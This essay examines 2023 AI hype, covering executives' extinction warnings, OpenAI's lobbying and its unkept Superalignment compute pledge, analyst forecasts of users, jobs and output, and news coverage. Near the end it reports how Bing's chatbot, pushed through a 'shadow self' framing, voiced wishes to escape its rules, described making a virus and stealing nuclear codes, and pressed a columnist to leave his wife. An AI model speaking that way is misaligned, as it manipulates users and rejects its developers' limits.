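In June, at an event in India, Altman called AI "wildly overhyped in the short term". He was answering a question about investors, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says there's 'too much of an investor frenzy'* (2023), although the headline made it sound as if he had changed his mind. Prakash (2023), in *Even OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks people are going a little too crazy*, also reported that Altman went on to say that if OpenAI made the progress it expected, nobody would know how to value the result, and "whatever they're thinking is probably too low".

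Altman also said that none of the current systems really mattered, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI founder Sam Altman warns against too much short-term AI hype*. After FLI's letter, he had already told the *New York Times* that the hype was "totally out of control for the short term", even if everything OpenAI hoped for was right in the long term. Futurism's *Well, That's Convenient* pointed out how well such comments suited a company that had just become rich from the excitement.

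Altman's remark was a reason to expect less of GPT-4 and more of its successors. An investor who believed both parts of it would avoid the latest start-up built on a chatbot but stay confident in a laboratory that was trying to build AGI.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the 22-word statement, along with Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 professors of AI. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the musician Grimes.

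David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a long letter. Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. The centre also argued that many experts were reluctant to talk about extreme risks, and it hoped a public list of names would make it easier for them to do so.

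The one-sentence extinction warning gave people less to disagree with than FLI's longer letter, but signatories still interpreted it differently. Two days after it came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote on his blog that he did not think AI threatened humanity with extinction. He had taken the warning to mean that AI was a serious risk but "not something to panic over", and the headlines had surprised him.

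The statement includes no date or probability. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2090 could sign it as readily as someone who expected it in 2030, and even a 1% chance of extinction would justify making the risk a priority. The signatures were good evidence that many experts took the danger seriously, but they didn't show how soon those experts expected superintelligence.

Politicians quickly took up the statement. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared it on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". In November he hosted an international summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole statement to the European Parliament in her annual address on 13 September and proposed a global panel on AI like the one on climate change. She also told the parliament that AI was moving faster than even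 its developers had expected. This was her own claim, but listeners could easily have thought it was part of the statement the experts had signed.

### Did the executives believe it?

Several of the executives who signed the statement had held similar views before they had anything to sell, which suggests that they meant it. In February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, Altman wrote the sentence that Blumenthal later quoted. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who also signed, had called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed about what he unleashed*, presented 15 of Altman's warnings as a growing panic. But Altman evidently had both the fear and the ambition from the start, since the article opens with his 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there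 would be great companies in the meantime.

Altman also made a version of the argument in private. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The email, which later became public through a court case, is better evidence of his views than a press release, but it is imperfect because Musk was already worried about AI and Altman wanted his support.

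Belief also explains better than the other two explanations why people with nothing to sell agreed. Most of the professors who signed had no stake in OpenAI. Hinton left Google that May so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how it affected the company. He was 75 and old enough to retire anyway, so leaving may not have been much of a sacrifice. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did.

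Even Marcus told the senators that Altman's sincerity was "very apparent physically" to somebody sitting next to him. This is weak evidence, since people are bad at detecting insincerity from someone's manner. Marcus later changed his mind, and wrote in the *Guardian* in 2024 that he and the Senate had "probably been played". The older statements are more convincing. They make it likely that Altman and Legg really thought AI could be catastrophic, but don't show that either man thought the catastrophe was near.

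### Warnings as advertising

A company might also warn about its product because the warning makes the product sound powerful. If so, the warnings would probably appear when the company needs money or staff, and would leave its current products looking safe.

OpenAI's May 2023 statement fits the second prediction well. OpenAI put the risks of existing systems on the same level as those of other internet technologies and feared only systems that did not exist yet, so a business customer could read the whole text without worrying about ChatGPT. The July announcement fits the first prediction, since it was partly a job advertisement and recruiters have an obvious reason to describe a problem as urgent. OpenAI told experienced machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!"

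Other facts are harder to explain as advertising. OpenAI did not need to frighten people into using ChatGPT, which already had more users than the company could easily serve. Altman told the senators that OpenAI was so short of chips that "the less people use our products, the better". Microsoft had agreed to its largest investment in OpenAI in January, before any of the three texts appeared. Advertising also cannot explain why so many academics signed. The warnings probably did help OpenAI attract talent and attention, but they would have done so even if the company was sincere, so this benefit is weak evidence of its motive.

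Tobacco companies also sold a dangerous product, and they spent decades casting doubt on the evidence against it. The AI executives look better by comparison, but only up to a point, because tobacco companies faced lawsuits over people who were already ill, and nobody could sue OpenAI over a superintelligence that did not exist.

### Warnings as lobbying

The third explanation is that executives wanted to influence the rules governments were about to write. If so, they would have asked for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, and resisted any rule that limited their own business.

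OpenAI wanted licences and inspections only for models above a high threshold. Altman told the senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that small companies and open-source projects should be spared, though critics usually accused him of wanting the opposite. But a threshold also protects the leaders from any small company that grows large enough to reach it, because by then the leaders would have lawyers, auditors and a working relationship with the licensing agency. Marcus warned the senators about regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to control. He gave the example of requirements so heavy that "only the big players can do it".

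The second prediction has proved more accurate, at least for OpenAI. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, arguing that this was a matter for the federal government. Altman had asked in May 2023 for an agency with the power to license powerful models, but in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company could release one would be "disastrous".

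Blumenthal told the witnesses in 2023 that many industries come to Congress in favour of rules, "but not those rules", though he thought OpenAI's willingness was genuine. Altman may have changed his mind for honest reasons, such as competition from China. But Anthropic, whose leaders had signed the same statement about extinction, gave the Californian bill cautious support after lawmakers amended it. Belief explains the warnings well, but commercial interest better explains how OpenAI responded to proposed legislation.

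### What the warnings cost

Most of the warnings involved no commitment and little risk for the people who made them. Signing the one-sentence extinction warning did not oblige anyone to act, and Altman's Senate testimony, although given under oath, was too vague to be false. He told the senators that he had "no equity in OpenAI", which would make his warnings more credible. But he had a small indirect stake through the investment firm Y Combinator, and Marcus later criticised him for not mentioning it.

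In the February essay, Altman pointed out that OpenAI capped its investors' returns and that a nonprofit board could override their interests for the sake of safety. OpenAI abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025.

OpenAI made its most expensive promise in the July announcement, committing 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to controlling superintelligence, over four years. Computing power was scarce, and any used for safety research could not be used to train or sell models. In posts included in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), Leike called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, probably more than humanity had spent on it before.

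The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date". Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100,000 units by July 2023. It would have promised 20,000 units, or 5,000 a year for four years. If it acquired another 300,000 units over that period, the 20,000 would be only 5% of the total. Even so, keeping the promise would have been credible evidence that OpenAI took superintelligence seriously, since a company that dismissed the idea would hardly have given up a fifth of its existing computing power to prepare for it.

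OpenAI apparently never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune (2024). They were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. An outsider who had treated the promise as already kept would have given OpenAI too much credit. Sutskever and Leike may still have meant the promise and then lost an argument inside the company.

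### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI are "deep hype". Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product eventually arrives and disappoints people. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which makes it almost impossible to check and lets the excitement continue for years. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it. Four are about what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

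In this account, warnings and promises both make AGI seem inevitable, and warnings also make the people building it look like its responsible guardians. This resembles criti-hype, except that the criticism comes from the company itself.

Altman's February essay fits the description closely. He promised abundance, warned of "existential" risks and gave no date, so nothing that happened in 2023 or 2024 could have proved him wrong. The later texts fit less well because they have deadlines. Anyone can check in July 2027 whether researchers know how to control a superintelligence, and journalists found out about the computing power in less than a year.

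Belsunces Gonçalves also lists several dated forecasts, including Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and Hassabis's suggestion of 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that such dates keep moving, often to suit funding and competition, but does not compare them with any company's funding rounds. Legg was still giving the same estimate in 2023. The paper also incorrectly places FLI's letter after Altman's Senate testimony. The letter came out seven weeks before the testimony.

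Vague wording makes a promise or prediction harder to check than a distant date does. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of something happening by 2033, readers can score that forecast along with the person's others. They can't do this with "conceivable by 2033", which will never be wrong. OpenAI used words like "conceivable" in its claims about when powerful AI would arrive. It stated its own obligations more plainly, so outsiders could test them, and it failed to meet one within a year.

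Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, but acknowledges that researchers disagree. If it is feasible, the same long-range promises might be premature or badly supported without being empty.

### How the warnings affected readers

Critics of the extinction statement often argued that it would distract people from the harms AI was already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about how much various risks worried them. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random and registered their plans in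 advance, which makes their results much stronger than those of the Existential Risk Observatory's small survey.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they had read, participants were much more concerned about these harms than about extinction. So the critics seem to have been wrong about the public. They could still be right about politicians and research funders who, unlike survey participants, may have to choose between problems because their time and money are limited.

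The experiments suggest that warnings like those of 2023 can change how people feel about AI. But neither Hoes and Gilardi nor the Observatory asked participants when they expected superintelligence.

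## Reports by banks, consultancies and market researchers

In 2023, analysts outside the AI laboratories also published large estimates of how many people used ChatGPT, how many jobs it might affect and how much money it might make. Banks and consultancies wrote for investors and managers who wanted these figures. None of the four best-known reports forecast superintelligence, but they gave people who had never thought about it a reason to take AI seriously.

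### 100 million users

On 1 February 2023, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, two months after its release. Hu reported for Reuters, in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest growing user base*, that the analysts could not recall a faster rise in 20 years of following the internet.

UBS relied on Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT averaged about 13 million different visitors a day in January. Based on that average alone, the monthly total could have been anywhere from 13 million, if the same people visited every day, to about 400 million, if nobody came back. A total of 100 million means that the average visitor used ChatGPT on about four days that month.

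Wodecki (2023), whose publication had received the UBS note, gave the total as 123 million in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* and used "unique visitors" and "active users" interchangeably. The two differ because traffic firms often count devices or browsers, so someone with a phone and a laptop may be counted as two visitors. The UBS estimate was still roughly right, since OpenAI announced in November that ChatGPT had 100 million users a week.

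The comparison with other companies was less useful as a sign of ChatGPT's importance, because growth also depends on how easy a product is to join. TikTok had taken nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years, but people had to install those apps, while ChatGPT was a free website. Meta's Threads broke the record in July 2023, passing 100 million sign-ups in five days, because anyone with an Instagram account could join almost instantly. The UBS analyst Lloyd Walmsley had warned that some of ChatGPT's visitors might be "just coming to look", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January*.

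The record was soon treated as established fact. In *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023) used the word "estimated" in their introduction, but their abstract opens by stating without qualification that ChatGPT set a new record.

### How Goldman Sachs counted 300 million jobs

On 26 March 2023 the Goldman Sachs economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that generative AI "could expose the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs to automation". They used an American government database that breaks more than 900 occupations down into 39 kinds of work activity. They judged that AI could take over 13 of these, such as processing information and scheduling work, but only up to level 4 on the database's seven-point scale of difficulty. They therefore assumed that AI could work out the interest cost of financing a new building, a level 4 task, but could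 not analyse the cost of medical care in every American hospital, which is level 6.

The economists then calculated what share of each occupation's work AI could do, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. They assumed that AI could not automate occupations that mostly involve outdoor or manual work. After weighting each occupation by the number of people in it, they estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of American work. The share was 46% in office administration, 44% in law and 6% in construction. They estimated a similar total for Europe and, assuming that AI would not affect farming in poorer countries, 18% for the world.

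If 300 million jobs are 18% of the total counted, that total is about 1.7 billion. This is roughly half the number of people in work worldwide, so the count presumably excludes part-time work or countries without suitable data.

Hardly any of this came from watching AI do a job. The economists decided which activities AI could handle by reading earlier studies of its likely uses. When they varied the difficulty limit and the exclusion of physical work, the American share ranged from 14% to 35%. They also wrongly described generative AI as a contest between two networks, one producing output and the other trying to tell it from human work. Some older image generators work like that, but ChatGPT does not. The mistake does not affect the arithmetic, but it suggests that the economists had no special insight into what AI would do next.

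### From "exposed" to "lost"

Suppose an office employs four clerks and AI could do a quarter of each clerk's work. The equivalent of one full-time job is then exposed to automation. That exposure is the same whether the employer dismisses one clerk and divides the remaining work among the other three, or keeps all four and has them do more.

Hatzius and colleagues expected AI to assist many more workers than it replaced. For illustration, they assumed that it would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the tasks, and assist those in jobs where it could do between 10% and 49%. By that rule, AI would replace 7% of American workers, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. They also assumed that most replaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive.

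Coverage dropped these distinctions within days. On 29 March SiliconANGLE's *Goldman Sachs report says AI could put 300 million jobs at risk* (2023) described AI as "automating about 300 million jobs over the next decade". The economists had given no date for the 300 million. Their ten-year period applied only to the rise in productivity, and began when about half of businesses would be using the technology. On 4 April Banks (2023) wrote on Twitter that Goldman Sachs had predicted "300 million jobs will be lost to automation". The same thread correctly reported that two-thirds of jobs were exposed to "some" automation, so Banks had evidently seen the correct wording.

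Canadian HR Reporter's *'Significant disruption': 300 million jobs at risk due to AI* uses "at risk" in its headline and "could expose" in its first sentence. "At risk" is easy to misread, because to an economist it may mean only that AI could do some of a job's tasks, while most readers would take it to mean that people could lose their jobs.

### A 7% rise in world output

The economists also estimated that AI could raise world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years, which is about 0.7% a year. People who expect superintelligence often predict much faster growth, because machines that could do all human work, including research, could also design and build more machines. In a 2021 study of this possibility, Tom Davidson of the foundation Open Philanthropy used "explosive growth" to mean growth of at least 30% a year.

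The table shows what each rate would do to a world economy that starts at 100 and would otherwise grow by 3% a year.

| Assumption | Size after ten years |
|---|---|
| 3% growth, without generative AI | 134 |
| The same, plus Goldman's 7% | 144 |
| The same, plus 2.9 points a year, Goldman's highest American estimate | 177 |
| 30% growth a year | 1,379 |

Hatzius and colleagues also estimated that AI could add 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth across the countries they covered. That would raise output by about 15% in ten years, about twice the report's 7% figure. Slower adoption in poorer countries may explain part of the gap. Even a 15% increase is a small fraction of what explosive growth would bring.

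Goldman Sachs economists estimated that generative AI would raise US productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, about as much as electric motors and personal computers had. Productivity took off about 20 years after each of those inventions. If generative AI followed the same schedule, the boom would begin in the early 2040s. The economists were so unsure of the size and timing that they left AI out of their regular forecasts. When they later added it, they expected it to contribute 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034, according to Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*.

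The economists capped the difficulty of the tasks that AI could do, so they assumed from the start that people would still do most of the work. Someone who expected AI to pass level 7 within a decade would have rejected that assumption. The economists were estimating the value of a better ChatGPT, and their estimates are not evidence that superintelligence was far away.

### McKinsey's trillions

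In June 2023 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. Its researchers estimated the value to companies of 63 uses, such as answering customers' questions, across 16 business functions. They then added up the results as if companies worldwide had adopted every use. MediaPost's *McKinsey Analyzes Economic Impact Of Generative AI* reported that the total would roughly double if it included generative AI built into software that people already used for other tasks.

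McKinsey compared the sum to Britain's entire output in 2021, which was $3.1 trillion. *Economic Forecast — GenAI Boom*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, made a less dramatic comparison, putting the sum at 2% to 4% of world output.

McKinsey also estimated that other kinds of AI could be worth $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion a year, and that generative AI would raise this by 15% to 40%, according to TechInformed's *Generative AI could allow for trillions of dollars worth of productivity gains*. McKinsey seems to have calculated the 15% by dividing its lowest estimate for generative AI by its highest for other AI, and the 40% by dividing its highest for generative AI by its lowest for other AI. Using the two low estimates together gives an increase of about 24%, and using the two high ones gives about 25%. The wide range therefore comes more from how McKinsey combined the numbers than from uncertainty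 about the ratio.

In a separate analysis of about 850 occupations, McKinsey considered how quickly companies might adopt the technology, with scenarios running from 2040 to 2060. News reports usually omitted those dates. Consultancy.eu's *Generative AI can add up to $4.4 trillion in productivity annually* (2023) told readers to expect the money "in the coming years". McKinsey sells advice to companies deciding whether to adopt AI, and a potential gain of trillions gives them a reason to buy that advice. The firm therefore had little reason to choose cautious assumptions, though this doesn't make the estimate wrong.

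### Gartner's curve

Gartner, which advises companies on technology, introduced its hype cycle in 1995. The cycle is a curve showing how expectations of a new technology change over five phases. A breakthrough attracts attention in the "technology trigger", and publicity raises expectations to the "peak of inflated expectations". Expectations collapse into the "trough of disillusionment" when early products fail to deliver. They recover along the "slope of enlightenment" as companies learn what the technology is good for, and level off at the "plateau of productivity" when it becomes ordinary.

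On 16 August 2023 Gartner (2023) placed generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle and projected that it would bring "transformational benefit within two to five years". The firm therefore told clients that expectations were too high, but also that the technology would soon change their business. Cabral (2023), in *Generative AI is among 2023's most overhyped emerging technology, Gartner says*, emphasized the inflated expectations and gave the wait for benefits as two to ten years, which was Gartner's range for all the technologies on the chart.

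Gartner's analysts decide where each technology belongs on the hype cycle, and outsiders have no published formula for reproducing their decisions. The meaning of the vertical axis is also unclear. Shi and Herniman (2023) point out in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* that users of the model sometimes treat the axis as a measure of expectations and sometimes as a measure of visibility. The two can move in opposite directions, for example when a scandal makes a technology more visible but lowers what people expect of it.

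The firm also draws more than 90 of these curves a year, according to VentureBeat's *Gartner Hype Cycle places generative AI on the Peak of Inflated Expectations* (2023). In August 2024 Gartner (2024) put generative AI for companies' finance departments at the peak, and in the same week announced that generative AI as a whole had passed it. Both could be true, since finance departments may have adopted the technology later than other departments. But with so many curves, it is hard to say what would count as a mistake by Gartner.

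Many technologies do not appear to follow the curve. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found that the results did not match the firm's account. They thought that peaks and disappointments were worth studying, but not necessarily with Gartner's model. An analysis of the curves since 2000, described in Wikipedia's *Gartner hype cycle*, found that few technologies passed through a recognisable cycle and that Gartner had missed most of the important technologies early on. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

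Some evidence does support the hype cycle. Shi and Herniman describe a study of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of a hype cycle for all three fuels it covered. They conclude that researchers have mostly confirmed that hype cycles exist, without explaining why expectations rise and fall. Hype followed by disappointment is evidently common enough for the curve to look familiar. The recovery, which is the part that reassures Gartner's clients, is less well supported.

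In August 2023 Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle. This was a prediction that enthusiasm would fall, because a peak can be identified only after the decline has begun. The curve offered clients little evidence for the prediction beyond the fact that enthusiasm was high. An investor who sold on that basis would have missed most of the boom in AI shares. The placement also had no bearing on when AGI would arrive, because the curve tracks expectations of a technology, and people can be disappointed by current products while the next generation improves quickly.

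### ARK's countdown to AGI

ARK Invest (2024), an American company that sells funds of technology shares, published a forecast of AGI in its annual *Big Ideas* report. It plotted how many years away forecasters on Metaculus thought the first general AI system was. The average fell from 80 years before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020 to 8 years by 3 January 2024.

ARK extended the chart in two ways. If the forecasters were now right, AGI would arrive at about the start of 2032. If they were still overestimating the wait, they would have to keep shortening their estimates. The estimated wait had fallen tenfold in about four years, and another such fall would bring it under a year by 2028.

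It is doubtful that the revisions reflect a continuing error. If forecasters could tell that their estimate would be two years shorter next year, they should shorten it now. A series of revisions in one direction suggests that they were too slow to react to new models, as people often are, but they may since have caught up or overreacted. The wait also gets shorter because time passes. Someone who always expects AGI in 2032 predicts a wait of 8 years in 2024 and 4 years in 2028, and on ARK's logarithmic scale this decline gets steeper every year.

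By July 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the same kind of system was November 2030, a little over four years away. If the earlier trend had continued, the wait would have been about two years. Forecasters had moved the date about a year earlier since ARK drew its chart, as ARK expected, but much more slowly.

The system also falls well short of superintelligence. It has to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and do well on tests of knowledge and reasoning, among other tasks. ARK profits when people buy its funds, and a chart that shows AGI arriving sooner than experts expect is good advertising for them. In April 2024 its venture fund bought a stake in OpenAI.

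ARK's chart came out too late to explain any change of mind in 2022 or 2023, but it shows how shorter forecasts can encourage even shorter ones. Forecasters shortened their timelines after seeing new models. ARK then used the shorter timelines as evidence that AGI might come even sooner, although its chart added no information about AI beyond the Metaculus forecast.

### Sequoia's missing revenue

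In September 2023 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked in *AI's $200B Question* who would pay for all the chips that AI companies were buying. He started from an estimate that Nvidia would soon be selling $50 billion of AI chips a year. He assumed that every dollar spent on chips required another for the energy to run them, which brought the total to $100 billion. The companies using the chips would want to keep half their revenue as profit, so they would need $200 billion in revenue over the life of the chips.

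Cahn then guessed how much revenue AI was bringing in. His figures, which he called "dummy assumptions", were $1 billion for OpenAI, $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for six other companies. They total $71 billion, which leaves a gap of $129 billion, though Cahn gave it as "$125B+".

The calculation's two figures are not directly comparable, because the $200 billion is revenue over the lifetime of the chips and the $71 billion is for a single year. If the chips last four years, one year's purchases need to bring in only $50 billion a year. But if companies keep buying at the same rate, by the fourth year they would be running four years' worth of chips and would need $200 billion a year. Cahn therefore showed that AI revenue had to grow substantially and quickly, but not that the chips already bought were a bad investment.

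Cahn did not doubt the technology, but he thought companies were building too many data centres. He expected some investors to lose money and the glut to make AI cheaper for everyone else. Lower prices suited Sequoia, which invests in start-ups that rent computing power, and Cahn ended by inviting their founders to email him. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capitalists thrive on hype and encourage entrepreneurs to promise too much. Cahn's essay is a partial exception, because he questioned the spending of the whole industry, including OpenAI, in which Sequoia held shares. In June 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*, he tripled his earlier figure and wrote about a bubble.

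Lack of revenue is weak evidence of how close superintelligence is, since a laboratory could be losing billions of dollars a year and still be only two years from building it. The spending is more informative because, unlike a post or an open letter, it costs companies a lot of money. Companies that spent $50 billion on chips before they had the customers must have expected demand to grow. But they may have expected only to sell many chatbots and coding assistants, and fear of falling behind a rival would have led them to buy the same chips.

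### Who used the numbers

The four best-known reports could have led people to expect superintelligence sooner if those who already expected it soon had used them as evidence, but few such cases are documented. FLI asked in its letter whether people should "automate away all the jobs", but the letter is dated four days before the Goldman Sachs report to which the question seems to respond. Neither the extinction statement in May nor OpenAI's case for preparing for superintelligence contained economic figures.

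Influence in the other direction is easier to show. Hatzius and colleagues cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 for the model's higher exam scores and greater accuracy, as FLI had. The bank's reputation gave OpenAI's results a wider audience, but the bank did not test them independently. On 29 March SiliconANGLE mentioned the call for a pause in its story about the 300 million jobs, so readers could take the economic forecast and the warning about uncontrollable AI as support for each other. Readers probably did this often, but nobody seems to have measured it.

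The reports may have had more effect on investment. Hatzius and colleagues found that companies whose managers talked more about AI when presenting their results went on to invest more. This correlation doesn't show that the talk led to the investment, since managers who already plan to spend on AI have a reason to mention it. But if the reports' large estimates did persuade managers to spend, some of that money would have paid for the next generation of models.

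The job estimates apparently did not dominate discussion of ChatGPT on Twitter. Koonchanok and colleagues sorted 314,645 tweets tagged #ChatGPT, posted from December 2022 to June 2023, by subject. Tweets about jobs were more negative than most, but jobs were not among the five most common subjects in any month. In April, just after the Goldman Sachs report, the most common subject was Italy, whose data protection authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT. The researchers could not assign almost half of the tweets to a subject, so they may have missed some of the discussion. Negative tweets fell from 22% of the total in December to 14% in June, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that 300 million jobs would soon be lost.

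## Newspaper coverage of ChatGPT and Bing

Journalists began to leave out the Goldman Sachs economists' caveats within days. Some had treated a newspaper columnist's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in much the same way six weeks earlier, reporting it as if the chatbot wanted to be alive. Researchers have since analysed thousands of news articles about AI from this period, and a Dutch team tested whether such articles changed readers' opinions.

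### Kevin Roose and Sydney

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023 and at first let only a small group of testers use it. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, although Microsoft did not confirm this until March. One tester was Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, who had just written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He talked to the chatbot for two hours on the evening of 14 February. Two days later he published the transcript with a column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), in which he wrote that he had trouble sleeping after the conversation.

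The chatbot's supposed wish to be alive came in response to a question about Carl Jung's idea of the shadow self, the part of the mind that people hide. Roose explained the idea and asked what the chatbot's shadow self was like. It replied that it did not know whether it had one and was "just a chat mode". Roose asked it to try anyway and to be as unfiltered as possible. It said "this is not the real me" and added, "If I have a shadow self, I think it would feel like this", before writing that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive.

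Roose pressed for the darkest things this shadow self could imagine. The chatbot wrote about making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes before a safety filter deleted the answer. It then asked him to stop and called him "pushy or manipulative". The conversation became friendly again, and Roose told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it. It soon told him that its secret name was Sydney and that it loved him. Sydney was Microsoft's code name for the project. The name had already leaked, and Roose had mentioned it at the start. For much of the next hour the chatbot insisted that he did not love his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

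As with LaMDA, the most likely explanation is that the model was plausibly continuing a conversation that included its own earlier answers. After an hour of questions about secret desires, the conversation read like a story about a machine that longs to escape, and a declaration of love could plausibly come next in such a story. Roose similarly wondered whether the model was drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared the exchange to improvised theatre, in which actors go along with whatever their partners propose.

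The best evidence for this explanation is a part of the transcript that attracted little attention. Roose asked for the names of the chatbot's makers, and it gave Alice, Bob and Carol, the stock names in computer science textbooks. When he asked for surnames, it added Smith, Jones and Lee and told a funny story about each, including one in which Carol Lee forgot the words to a love song. Roose could not find them on the companies' websites, and the chatbot said they used false names for security. He then suggested that its makers were afraid it would become too powerful and betray them, and it repeated his sentence almost word for word. The chatbot was evidently producing whatever fitted the conversation, so its account of its desires is no better evidence than its stories about its makers.

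Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, though he thought the length of the conversation might have contributed. Other testers had got into arguments with it or received threats. Microsoft had released a product whose behaviour it could not predict, a problem whether or not the chatbot wanted anything. On 17 February the company limited conversations to five questions.

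### How the "if" disappeared

The chatbot was describing what a shadow self would want if it had one. Roose quoted this condition in the middle of his column but left it out near the top, where he wrote that the chatbot had told him it wanted to break its rules and become a human. The *Times* put "I Want to Be Alive" in the headline above the transcript. Roose also wrote that the chatbot was not sentient and could not carry out any of its destructive ideas.

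Other writers reported the chatbot's desire without the condition attached to it. On 17 February Fortune (2023) reported that Bing was "continually professing adoration for its users", although its main example was Roose. A week later, after the *Times* had put the story on its front page, Fortune wrote that the chatbot had told Roose it wanted to escape from the search engine. Blaze Media's *'I want to be powerful'* stated in its headline that the chatbot "wants to be alive". The novelist Mary Gaitskill wrote in an essay that the chatbot had dropped its helpful manner and "declared its desire" to be alive and human.

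Roose recalled rolling his eyes at Blake Lemoine's claims about LaMDA. Both men had asked leading questions and received answers that went along with them, but Roose drew a more modest conclusion. He worried that such systems would learn to persuade people to do harmful things. Still, although he knew how the models worked, he ended his column with "a foreboding feeling that A.I. had crossed a threshold".

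The chatbot kept up a fluent argument for two hours, which was new evidence of what language models could do and a good reason for a reader of the transcript to expect superintelligence sooner. Readers could also have shortened their timelines because the chatbot talked of wanting freedom. That was a bad reason, since such talk was not evidence that it had goals, but it was the part of the transcript most people heard about.

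### Four motifs in the *New York Times*

Bareis identifies four motifs in the public discussion of chatbots and describes Roose's story as a peak of one of them. The study covers 86 *New York Times* articles, six companies' chatbot websites and statements by 17 prominent figures, including Altman, Musk and Hinton, from November 2022 to August 2024.

Bareis calls the first motif "strategic ignorance", meaning that companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge when they were built to produce plausible text. OpenAI's page invited users to "Ask me anything", and Meta's was almost identical, though Bareis notes that the pages for the Google, IBM and Mistral chatbots were more sober. The second motif, "the weird and eerie", is the mixture of awe and panic at a machine that seems human, as in Roose's column. The third is a battle between technology giants. In the fourth, "crossing the line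 of the normal", AI leads to either apocalypse or salvation, and Bareis's main examples are the open letters of 2023.

Bareis found that the battle metaphor came more from the *Times* than from the executives. In early February 2023 the paper ran a headline about an "A.I. arms race". In March, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. He had reason to dislike it, since most commentators thought Google was losing. The *Times* may have exaggerated the contest, but Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, was also happy to call it a race. He announced at the Bing launch that "the race starts today" and told the *Verge* that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

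Bareis hand-picked the 86 articles from several hundred search results, focusing on those about what chatbots could do. Close reading of such a sample can show how a motif works, but not how common it was.

### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

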